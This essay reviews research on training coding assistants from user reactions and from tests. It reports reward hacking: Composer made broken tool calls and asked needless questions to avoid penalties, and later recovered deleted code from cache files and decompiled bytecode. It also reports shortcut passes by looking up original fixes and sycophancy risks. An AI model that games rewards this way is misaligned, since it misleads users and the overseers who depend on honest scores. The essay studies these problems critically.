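The team concludes that rejected responses still contain a lot worth learning. That is plausible, because an assistant may open the right files, run the right commands and then get one condition wrong. But it doesn't explain why giving these responses half weight did worse than giving them none, or why the score jumped by more than nine points between weights of 0.5 and 0.8. Some of this may be chance. The error bars in the main comparison show how much scores varied when the team evaluated a model repeatedly, but not how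 much they would vary if it retrained the model from the start, which makes a gain of 2.6 points hard to interpret.

The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Span-KTO's results. If leaving out the rejected responses lowers the score by 4.6 points, one would expect training against them to lower it further, yet Span-KTO does this and has the highest scores. Neutral responses may contain the same routine steps as rejected ones. Imitating the neutral responses would then keep those steps probable, and the penalty would act mainly on whatever is specific to rejected work. Alternatively, the gain may come from the form of the loss function or from the training settings, and have little to do with which responses users complained about.

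Tests of individual settings give some support to the second explanation. Span-KTO averaged 47.8% with β at 0.01, but only 45.5% at 0.005 and 43.8% at 0.02, the last of which is below weighted fine-tuning. The length of training mattered even more. The 47.8% is the best result within two passes over the data. In a separate test with at most one pass, the same settings (β at 0.01, λ_l at 1) averaged only 42.2%, hardly better than plain fine-tuning's 41.8%. The team compares the best saved version of each model but doesn't report how many passes the other two methods had. It also appears to have picked the settings and saved versions by their scores on the benchmarks it reports, which tends to favour the method with more settings to try.

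The results for weighting negative spans are also surprising. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise giving more weight to the scarcer kind of example, so that desirable examples count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as undesirable ones in total. The Qwen data has nearly six complaints for every approval, so under this advice each approval would count about six to nine times as much as a complaint. The team moved in that direction by lowering the coefficient on negative spans, but scores fell from 42.2% at 1.0 to 41.3% at 0.6 and 40.5% at 0.3. The team reports no results above 1.0, so complaints might deserve even more weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues allow exceptions where avoiding bad outputs matters most, and repairing software may be one.

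### The missing controls

The simplest way to separate the two explanations would be to shuffle the labels, but the team does not report doing this. They could randomly reassign the positive, neutral and negative labels among the responses, keeping the number of each the same, and run Span-KTO again. If the scores stayed high, the users' judgements could not be the cause.

This caution is justified because random rewards have produced large gains in Qwen models before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy verifiers, describes experiments in which reinforcement learning with random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

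Researchers disagree about why random rewards sometimes improve a model. One group attributes the gains to a feature of the training algorithm that amplifies the model's existing habits. Another suspects that the model had seen the test problems, because when given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A third group finds the algorithmic effect too small to act as a signal and reports gains in other model families. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also cites experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

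Span-KTO is a different algorithm, so the first explanation may not apply to it. Familiarity with the test problems could still affect the SWE-bench results, because that benchmark draws on public projects. Aone-bench is internal and less likely to have leaked into a model's earlier training, so the 13.3-point gain on it is the hardest result to dismiss.

As a second control, the team could train one model on users' labels and another on test results, using only responses that tests can check. Comparing the two models would show how much the users' labels add, or how much their mistakes hurt performance. Training on complaints and approvals separately would also help. Many complaints report faulty execution, sometimes with only a pasted error. The whole gain could come from these complaints, and the experiment would then show very little about the value of praise.

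*The Verification Horizon* also doesn't name the starting model for these experiments or give its scores before training. Imitating old logs can make a good model worse, so Span-KTO might lead partly because it avoided that damage. The scores could also include illegitimate passes. Elsewhere, the paper reports that a Qwen model trained with test rewards passed 41% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in runs that a monitor flagged for shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix. It gives no such breakdown for the models trained on user feedback.

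### Behaviour on unsolved tasks

The team also examined how the model behaves when it can't solve a task. A judging agent read the records from SWE-bench Verified and scored them from 0 to 4 on the six complaint categories used in labelling, with higher scores for better behaviour. On solved tasks, Span-KTO's scores were between 0.5% and 6.8% higher than the baseline's. On unsolved tasks, they were 34.5% higher for efficiency, 26.5% higher for communication and 13.9% higher for execution errors. The two models failed on different tasks. Because Span-KTO solved more, the tasks it failed were probably harder, which should have lowered its scores.

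The team infers that the model gets stuck less often, makes fewer technical mistakes and explains problems more clearly, all of which users would welcome. But under the scoring instructions, the judge estimates the risk of negative user feedback, and should deduct little or nothing for wrong code if the process was honest and careful. The scores therefore measure something close to what the labels already measured: whether a user would be annoyed.

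One criterion under "execution error" bears directly on honesty. The judge checks whether the assistant's claims about testing match what it did, and gives the lowest score to claims that visible evidence contradicts. Under another criterion, it checks whether the assistant admits its limits, for instance when it can't view an image. Improvement here would be welcome because assistants often announce success too early. But the team publishes only the category's total score, and attributes its improvement to fewer syntax errors and incorrect commands. The team doesn't report how these scores compare with human ratings.

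None of the experiments measures *sycophancy*, which means pleasing the user at the expense of what is true or correct. The benchmark tasks don't include a user who might approve broken code or insist on a wrong diagnosis. A model could pass more tests while becoming better at making its failures sound acceptable. To detect that, the team would have to show users the work of both models, check it independently, and compare how often users approved incorrect work from each.

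### From one training run to many

The Qwen Team trained once, on old logs, whereas its data flywheel would repeat the training with each new version. Chen and colleagues tested KTO with repeated training in their game of picking out abstract shapes. Both KTO versions did worse than filtered fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning method. One got worse in the second and third cycles of retraining and began to issue contradictory commands such as "Deselect select". The researchers suspect that KTO works poorly with repeated fine-tuning, though they think better settings might help.

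Their most successful models learned only from positive reactions. Qwen's sessions contain few positive reactions, so a developer with similar data could hardly copy the approach without discarding most of the feedback. Imitating neutral responses might keep Span-KTO stable over several cycles, but the Qwen experiments cover only one.

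## Training on live use: accepted edits and corrections

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in assistant, already runs a loop like the one the Qwen Team proposes. It releases a model, records how users react, trains on those reactions and releases the next version within hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains why the company does this.

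Developers mostly train coding models in simulated environments, where the model works on a copy of a real project and a program scores the result. This suits coding better than robotics, because one computer can imitate another almost perfectly. But a deployed assistant also has to deal with the person directing it, and people are much harder to simulate than computers. A second model can play the user, but then the assistant learns from that model's mistakes about how people behave. Training on live use avoids those mistakes because the users are real, but it doesn't correct for the mistakes they make when they judge code.

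### When is a suggestion worth showing?

Cursor first used this approach for Tab, a model that predicts the user's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the user can accept it by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Wrong suggestions are distracting, so it is better to show nothing when the code so far doesn't contain enough information to predict what comes next. GitHub's Copilot used a separate filter that scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and skipped any that scored below 15%. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, built this decision into the reward so that the model itself would learn when to show nothing.

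Suppose an accepted suggestion earns a reward of a, a rejected one earns −b, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it has this expected reward:

```
a × p − b × (1 − p)  =  (a + b) × p − b
```

The expected reward is positive when p, the chance of acceptance, is greater than b / (a + b). In Cursor's example, an accepted suggestion earns a = 0.75 and a rejected one loses b = 0.25, so a suggestion is worth showing if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. At 40% the expected reward is 0.15, and at 10% it is −0.15. Only the ratio of a to b affects the threshold. At 3 to 1, three rejections cancel out one acceptance, while equal values would put the threshold at 50%.

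Training makes suggestions more probable in situations where users tend to accept them and less probable where they don't, without requiring the model to output p. With this simple reward, a closing bracket would get the same reward as a whole function. The reward Cursor actually uses also depends on the suggestion's size and on the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The higher accept rate would then come almost entirely from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. Fewer unwanted suggestions help users concentrate, but they don't show that the remaining suggestions contained better code.

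Acceptance is a fairly good signal for Tab because the user can see the whole suggestion and usually knows what they were about to type, so they are best placed to judge whether the two match. They can still accept a line with a bug, especially if they would have made the same mistake.

### A new Composer every five hours

Composer, Cursor's model for larger jobs, searches a project, runs commands and edits files. Each training cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor turns the users' reactions into rewards and updates all the model's parameters. It then runs the new version on a set of tests, including CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' sessions. If the scores don't drop significantly, Cursor releases the new version to users. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

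The speed keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. The basic reinforcement learning update, R × ∇log P, points towards a higher average reward only if the model being updated produced the answers. Suppose users complain about long explanations, and an update makes them shorter. Training on the same complaints again would shorten the explanations further, even if they were now the right length, whereas new feedback would no longer include those complaints. Jackson and colleagues give this kind of overshooting as one reason to avoid old data.

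In principle, a developer can correct for old data by weighting each answer by how much more or less likely the new model is to give it than the old model was. Chen and colleagues used this kind of weighting for their penalties. But over thousands of tokens these ratios become extreme, as they did in the worked example for Span-KTO. Cursor avoids most of the problem by collecting new data. For Tab, releasing a version and gathering the data for the next step takes only 1.5 to 2 hours.

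The batches also have to be large, because a user's reaction depends on much besides the quality of the answer. Suppose 20% of responses draw a complaint, about the share in the Qwen Team's data, and a better version cuts complaints by 3%, to 19.4% of responses. A developer would need roughly 35,000 responses from each version to be reasonably confident that the difference wasn't due to chance. It is even harder to determine, in a training step, which of many small changes in behaviour would help.

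Cursor evaluated the result on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares outcomes between users given different versions. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and its post omits the sample size, the margin of error, how long an edit had to stay in the codebase to count, and whether the percentages are relative.

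The first two measures are close to what the training rewarded, since the rewards came from users' responses and partly from the edits. The results therefore suggest that Cursor raised its reward on new sessions, which is hard with such noisy data, but they are much weaker evidence that the code was correct more often. The shop owner's export would have counted as a success on both measures, because the code with the wrong dates stayed in place and the last message was "works, thanks". Latency is a more independent measure, though faster answers may have put users in a better mood.

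When Cursor compares versions of the software around its models, it also uses a "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the codebase after fixed intervals. The owner's bug might lower the Keep Rate over a long enough interval, if somebody had found and fixed it by then.

### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Training on live use produced at least two reward hacks. The first involved invalid tool calls, which couldn't run. Cursor originally discarded these examples, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail and thus avoided the penalty for failing.

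On hard tasks, attempts with valid tool calls often failed, and each penalty made such attempts less probable. Attempts with broken calls got no penalty. Because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, lowering the probability of valid calls could make broken calls more probable, even if the model planned nothing. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

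In the second hack, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so a response without an edit couldn't earn a penalty for bad code. This hack is more awkward than the first because asking is often desirable. A question about time zones would have saved the shop owner a lot of trouble, and Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never reached a point where asking became worse than editing, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function, but it hasn't published either version.

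Tab's reward scheme suggests how such a hack can arise. Showing nothing earns 0, so Tab shows nothing when a suggestion is unlikely to be accepted. That is fine for autocomplete because the user keeps typing, but someone who gives an agent a task is waiting for the work. If the agent's edits earned 0.75 when accepted and −0.25 when rejected, and its questions earned 0, it would learn to ask whenever an edit had less than a 25% chance of acceptance. A penalty of 0.15 per question would lower that threshold to 10%. It would also discourage useful questions, so a developer would have to find a penalty that did more good than harm.

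If persistence means the share of edits that survive, a model can also score well by making only high-confidence edits and doing less of the work. Cursor also had to track the editing rate to detect this.

### Are reward hacks bug reports?

Cursor accepts that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any flaw in how the company collects data or computes rewards can become a way to score well. But Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are also harder to get away with than in a simulation, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users have work to do and won't tolerate cheating, so each attempted hack helps reveal a flaw in the reward. The researchers add that if the reward accurately captures what users want, a model that scores higher must be better.

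The two hacks fit this account only partly. Cursor learned from both, and both repairs sound sensible. But it found the unnecessary questions by monitoring the editing rate, and the post doesn't mention any user complaints about them. Both hacks were also easy to detect, because edits and invalid calls can be counted. If a model learned to describe unfinished work more confidently, the problem might not show up in such counts. Users would complain less and keep more of the code, so every number Cursor reports would improve.

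Cursor's later work also weakens the contrast with simulation, because it shows that cheating can be detected there too if someone checks how the model got its score. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training on projects from which an agent had deleted a feature. The model had to rewrite the feature so that the tests passed. In one case it worked out the deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor caught both with automated monitoring tools. Live training needs the same kind of inspection.

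Cursor's argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and that is the hardest condition to meet. Users want code that still works next week, but the reward has to rely on what they do now, and some of the best evidence about correctness arrives later. Most users currently react within an hour of an edit, which fits a five-hour cycle. The shop owner's accountant took a week, and on a five-hour cycle Cursor could have released more than 30 newer versions by then. The complaint would be good evidence about the code but would no longer be on-policy.

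Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks in the background and return to the user only every few hours. It thinks feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because people will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That seems plausible for failures the user can see. But a larger result takes longer to check, and one verdict would cover many more of the agent's decisions. If the owner had received the export, the filter and the crash fix as one job, "works, thanks" would have rewarded the wrong dates along with everything else.

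Cursor is also considering versions of its model for particular organisations or kinds of work, trained on feedback from the people who do that work. Engineers who test code carefully would presumably provide more useful feedback than those who approve any code that runs.

### Using the text of a correction

The repair tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggested that reducing a complaint to −1 discards much of the useful information in it. Several newer methods try to use the wording of complaints in training.

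The most direct comes from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. They show the model the conversation again, this time with the user's next message added as a preview of the future, and compute how probable the original response would now be. Each token gets its own score:

```
A = log π(token | conversation, next message, earlier tokens)
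    − log π(token | conversation, earlier tokens)
```

A is negative for tokens the model would be less likely to write after reading the user's reaction, and positive for tokens it would be more likely to write. Training makes the tokens with negative A less probable. The method uses no judge or labels. It relies on the model's ability to understand a complaint it has read, and trains the model to write what it would have written after reading the complaint, without needing to see it.

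In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet" and the user repeats the instruction. To illustrate with invented numbers, the probability of "YES" might rise from 0.90 to 0.92, giving a score of about 0.02, while the probability of the comma after it might fall from 0.60 to 0.05, giving a score of about −2.5. Nearly all of the penalty applies to the part the user objected to, whereas Span-KTO would apply the same multiplier to every token.

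In the example of the shop owner's crash, training on the pasted error should mainly lower the probability of the line that uses the end date without checking it. The steps in which the assistant found the right files should keep most of their probability. This works only if the model can identify the faulty line from the error. Training on the error wouldn't correct the wrong dates, because the error contains no information about them.

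Messages unrelated to the previous answer have little effect. When someone asks for 27 × 4 after receiving a draft email, the scores for the email are close to zero. The owner's request for a filter would probably have had a similarly small effect on the export. Span-KTO, by contrast, would have trained the model to imitate the export.

### Small gains from real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 real chatbot conversations, which an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on every main benchmark. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judges answers to general requests, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score on the maths and coding part of ArenaHard-v2 rose from 14.0 to 15.5. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval (37.9% to 46.1%) but dropped from 9.0 to 7.8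 on maths and coding.

Training on randomly chosen conversations slightly lowered Qwen3-8B's maths and coding score, from 14.0 to 13.4, while its AlpacaEval result still rose to 50.7%. The drop is fairly small for unfiltered data, but it affects skills that a coding assistant needs. The training was also off-policy, because the logged answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and the method might do better with a model's own answers.

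The model had not simply copied the logged answers. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the same answers, its AlpacaEval win rate fell to 18.9%, half of what it had been before training.

They also tested how quickly a model adapts to one person, this time with other language models playing the users. For a user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the user's preference flipped after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. This speed is useful for matters of taste, but it could be a problem if the user held a false belief about their code, because the method doesn't distinguish a preference from a mistake. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the reward function of the person in the conversation. They warn that it can't distinguish harmless feedback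 from adversarial feedback on its own.

### OpenClaw-RL: a vote and a hint

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the text of a correction with its polarity. The system is built for OpenClaw, an agent that works on a person's own computer. After each of the agent's actions, a judging model examines what happened next, which may be a user's reply or a program's output. It rates the action several times as good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority rating becomes the reward.

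The judge also checks whether the reply contains a meaningful correction and, if so, condenses it into a short hint. For example, if a user writes "you should have checked the file first", the hint would be to read the file before changing it. A reply like "thanks, looks good" gets a positive vote but no hint, because it contains no correction.

The researchers then add the hint to the original prompt and give this to the same model that produced the answer. With the hint, the model acts as a teacher, and without it as a student. For every position in the original answer, they compare how probable the teacher and the student consider the likeliest next tokens. Training moves the student towards the teacher, so that next time it will behave as if it had already received the hint. The complete loss for each token has two parts:

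```
loss = w_RL × (loss from the vote) + w_OPD × (loss from the hint)
```

Both weights are 1 by default. The first part applies equally to the whole response and is available for every response the judge scores. The second part is more precise but applies only where there was something to extract.

A hint can also destabilise training if it makes the teacher's answer very different from the student's, because the updates then pull the student towards text it would hardly ever produce. The researchers therefore have the judge write several hints and select the one that leaves the greatest overlap between the two models' most likely tokens. They also cap the difference in log-probability for any single token. In one tool-use experiment, answers kept getting longer during training, and half of them ended up hitting the length limit without the cap, compared with a fifth with it. The selection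 rule may pass over correct hints that call for a completely different approach, because these tend to leave little overlap.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-32B simulated three users working with maths exercises for schoolchildren: a student who wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the agent met these wishes at the first attempt three times in a row. When the three users shared one model, this took an average of 10.3 sessions with the combined loss, 14.1 with votes alone and 29.7 with hints alone. Two systems that store notes about the user instead of training the model took 14.5 and 14.9 sessions.

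The content of a correction therefore helped, but it didn't replace the vote. Learning was slowest with hints alone, probably because many replies yielded no hints. In a test with a larger model, the combined loss needed about 12.5 sessions with selected hints and 16.1 with random ones, and the random hints were no better than votes alone. When each user had a separate model, the combined loss took 15.0 sessions, practically the same as the 15.1 for the two note-taking systems.

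All of these wishes concern style, and a program can check them by looking for bold text, counting words or searching for "well done!". They don't test whether the agent learns to do correct work from users who may be wrong. The student's wish also conflicts with the interests of the teacher, who presumably wants to know who did the homework. *OpenClaw-RL* also includes training on software tasks, but the feedback there comes from tests and other program output, not users.

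### Rewriting the rejected answer

The content of a complaint can also be used to produce a better answer for the model to learn from. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for suitable complaints in a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users tried again with some feedback in about 26.5% of their messages and gave praise in only 1.25%. After the fifth round, retries with feedback made up 83% of messages.

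For each such message, the researchers had a model rewrite its previous answer using the user's feedback. They then paired the rewrite, as the better answer, with the original, as the worse one, for DPO. They also added a short description of the user's general preferences that a model had written from earlier conversations. This approach creates preference pairs, which coding sessions usually lack.

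In an evaluation where OpenAI's o3 model judged answers as the user might, the untrained model beat ChatGPT's original answers in 32.5% of cases. Training it on rewrites based on user feedback raised this to 52.0%. Training it instead on new answers, which the model wrote without access to the feedback or its first attempt, raised it to 46.3%, so more than two-thirds of the gain didn't depend on what the user had said.

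Filtering contributed more to the gains than the feedback did. The researchers threw out rewrites that a reward model considered worse than the original, then filtered the rest for general quality. Training on the rewrites gained 23.4 and 17.7 points on two sets of evaluations with these filters, but only 2.5 and 3.3 without them. This makes it doubtful that users can replace reward models. Judging from Liu and colleagues' comparison, such a filter may also remove some corrections that the user would have welcomed.

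The complaints also may not always match the answers. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept the users' messages and had a Llama model write new assistant responses around them. A user's complaint about ChatGPT's answer may therefore follow a Llama answer that doesn't have that fault.

Their experiment on reasoning used simulated users again. Each one received a wrong solution to a maths problem and pointed out where the mistake was, for instance in step 3, without correcting it. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. This is encouraging, because people can often locate a problem they can't fix. But the locations came from human experts who had checked every step, so the simulated users were about as reliable as users can get, whereas a real user may blame the wrong part of the program.

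| Experiment | Who reacted | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 1.5 | Real users during their work | Surviving edits, complaints, latency |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, general training | Real chatbot users, from logs | General benchmarks, including some maths and coding |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, adapting to one user | Simulated users | Style preferences |
| Wang and colleagues, personal agents | Simulated users | Sessions needed to learn a style |
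| Jin and colleagues, rewrites | Real chatbot users, with new assistant answers | Judged preference and general benchmarks |
| Jin and colleagues, reasoning | Simulated users who were right about the mistake | Accuracy on maths and science questions |

Unlike these experiments, the Qwen Team's experiment with Span-KTO combines real users' reactions to code with tests of that code, but it uses only whether each reaction was positive or negative.

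### Later versions of Composer

Cursor's publications on its later models mostly concern simulated tasks. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in copies of real Cursor sessions, with rewards for correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice. Other rewards cover communication and coding style. The team adds new rewards when monitoring finds odd behaviour, such as when the model writes long trains of thought in code comments or stops using any tool except the terminal.

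Real use still shapes this training through the choice of tasks and tests. In CursorBench, the median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. The median description is 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. The engineers who wrote these requests left much unsaid, as users do, so the assistant has to work out what they meant. But because the requests are recorded, the engineers can't object to the result as they could in live use.

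Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). To train it, Cursor used a method much like the hint method in *OpenClaw-RL*. The method inserts a short hint at the point in a session where the model went wrong, uses the model with the hint as the teacher, and updates the student for that turn only. The usual reward for the whole session still applies.

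Cursor's example is a call to a tool that doesn't exist. Among hundreds of valid calls, one such error hardly affects the final reward. A hint that lists the available tools makes the wrong call less likely at exactly that point and a valid one more likely. Cursor also used the method for coding style and communication. In the published example, an error message from the software prompted the hint, and the post doesn't say whether any hints came from users' corrections. It also gives no new figures for training on live reactions.

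Cursor has since moved to a larger model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was releasing Grok 4.5 after acquiring Cursor. Cursor describes the model as a joint project, trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data that include developers' interactions with agents. Such data could teach a model how developers work even if nobody turned their reactions into rewards, so we can't tell from the description how much users' approval contributed to the training.

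## The case for tests and other independent checks

If the assistant tells the shop owner that it has checked every date in the export, the owner has less reason to look. A test that enters an order and compares the date in the file gives the same result whether or not the assistant makes that claim. This is the main argument for training on tests instead of users' reactions. As long as the policy can't access the tests or a ready-made answer, it has to improve the code to raise its score, because describing the work more confidently has no effect on the test.

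Tests are also easy to repeat. Reinforcement learning usually compares several attempts at the same task, and a developer can run the same tests on all of them. A user normally sees one attempt and would be unlikely to judge the hundredth as carefully as the first. The developer can also run the tests on code from earlier rounds. In the shop owner's session, a good date test would fail on the first export, which would show where the bug came in. Tests can also cover cases that a user would rarely try, such as late-evening orders or old features that the new code might have broken.

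Mistakes in tests are also easier to correct than mistakes in user feedback. A developer who finds a faulty test can fix it and rescore every old answer, but to correct a mistaken "works, thanks", somebody would have to find the user and ask them to check the code again.

On this view, users still decide what the software should do, and tests check whether it does it. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on scoring code without running it, lists Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 among the models trained using such tests.

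### Learning from test results over several attempts

In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama models on about 12,700 problems from programming competitions. The model reads a problem and writes a program, which runs on a small set of *public* tests. If any test fails, the model sees the error and tries again, with a limit of three attempts. Once a program passes the public tests, or the attempts run out, a set of *private* tests helps decide the reward. The model never sees the private tests, because it could otherwise learn to copy the expected outputs from the error messages into its program.

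Each attempt has this reward:

```
reward = r − β × log( π(answer) / ρ(answer) )

r =  1     last attempt, and all tests pass
    −1     last attempt, and any test fails
    −0.2   the answer contains no valid code
     0     otherwise
```

Here π is the model in training and ρ is the model before training. The second term penalizes answers that have become much more probable than under ρ, which keeps the model from drifting too far, and β sets the penalty's strength.

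The method uses one final result to evaluate up to three attempts. For each attempt, it adds up the rewards from that point to the end. A second model, trained alongside the policy, predicts this sum. Training makes an attempt more probable if the actual sum is higher than predicted and less probable if it is lower.

Suppose the first answer contains no valid code, the second runs but fails a public test, and the third passes everything. Leaving out the β term, the sum for the first answer is −0.2 + 0 + 1 = 0.8. If the prediction was −0.2, the difference is 1.0, so even the invalid answer becomes more probable. With the same prediction, the difference for the second answer would be 1.2. The penalty therefore only makes the invalid answer gain less than the second.

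With this training, the larger model's solve rate on unseen problems rose from 27.5% to 40.1%. Much of the gain came from better use of feedback. Before training, the model solved 26.2% of problems with three independent attempts and 27.4% with three successive attempts and error messages. After training, it solved 30.3% and 40.1%, respectively. The untrained models had often resubmitted the same program despite the error message.

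Gehring and colleagues checked whether the trained models used the content of the feedback by replacing it with test results from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. The models then repaired far fewer errors, which shows that they had learned more than to keep trying different programs. This experiment checked the feedback shown during a session, not the reward, so it isn't the shuffled-label control missing from the Span-KTO experiments.

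Because tests are repeatable, researchers can also find out which failed attempts lead to good repairs. *MURPHY* (2025) generates several repairs from each failed program and uses their scores to score the original. In one version, the failed program gets the best score among its repairs, so a program that passes a quarter of its tests but leads to a perfect repair would get a perfect score. Another version averages the program's own score with those of its repairs. Neither would be practical with real users, who would have to react separately to every repair.

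Training can require a lot of hardware even when the tests take little compute to run. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that RLEF needed 288 graphics processors for a model with 8 billion parameters. The paper's own method, COBALT, records attempts in advance, cuts the records off at different points and trains the model to write only the next program. The reward depends mainly on the share of tests that this program passes. COBALT raised Qwen3 8B's score from 32.3% to 38.5% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems.

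COBALT relies on an argument from *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 2025) that a good enough model can recover from any earlier mistake in one step, because whether a program is correct depends only on the problem. This holds for a competition problem, which stays the same throughout. But in a session with a user, the request changes, and earlier code may already have affected the project's data or what the user wants next. Gehring and colleagues point out that their method improves a single solution and needs test cases, which aren't always available.

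### Correct fixes that fail, and incomplete ones that pass

Experts reviewed the tasks in SWE-bench Verified before release, which was supposed to make its tests reliable. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks (about 82).

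The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a specific implementation detail. One task was to make a diagramming tool take account of type hints in Python code. Its tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution with a differently named function fails. Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for features missing from the description. In one case, the original change had fixed three bugs, but the description covered only one.

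In training, such tests penalize correct work and reward the policy for guessing or remembering the original fix. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task text from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the project added in a later version.

The audit can't show how common these faults are among the other 362 tasks. It also mainly covered tasks that models had failed, so it was better suited to finding tests that reject correct work than tests that accept wrong work.

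OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. This time the reviewers also looked for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named such tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

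The best model had passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% are broken, at least 10 percentage points of that score must come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be correct solutions that happened to meet an unfair requirement, but we can't identify them from the score alone.

These faults all arise because the benchmarks use tests that were never meant to judge every possible solution to a short description. The tests come from open-source projects, where a contributor writes them for one particular change, often after long discussions with the maintainers.

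Developers can remove some of the bad tasks before training. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team built an agent that reads each task, explores the project and checks whether the request is clear and the tests match it. Some tests had checked for something entirely different from the request, and others had expected a typo in the output. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. The agent was less accurate at judging whether tests matched the request than whether the request was clear, so this kind of filter will miss some faults.

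The benchmark faults also make the absolute scores in the Span-KTO experiments less meaningful. The comparison between the three training methods is more reliable, because all three were scored on the same tests.

### When a model trusts a wrong test

A faulty test can do further harm if the model sees its result while working. Chen, Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two public tests, so that no correct program could pass them, and left the other tests unchanged. They gave six models several attempts at each problem. All six, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ended up with fewer correct programs than they had written at first. Models often abandoned a correct program and reinterpreted the problem to fit the wrong test.

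Training on correct tests had made this worse. The original Qwen3 8B made 229 such changes, and the trained model made 855. The trained model's solve rate fell from 47.0% on the first attempt to 41.4% after eight revisions. When the researchers added examples with wrong tests to the training data, the number of such changes dropped to 85 and the solve rate rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over the revisions.

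So training on tests can also teach a model to pass them even when they are wrong. In this case, the remedy was fairly simple because the researchers knew which tests they had falsified, but with users' replies they would first have to find out which users were wrong.

### Patches that maintainers would turn down

Even a fair test covers only part of what people want from code. The evaluation organisation METR asked four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to decide whether they would merge each of 296 AI-written patches (accept it into the project's main version). The maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or a model.

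*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, 2026) concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests. This figure allows for considerable inconsistency among the reviewers, who accepted only 68% of 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would be adjusted to 50%. After this correction, the models' average score was 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests, compared with 35 points before it.

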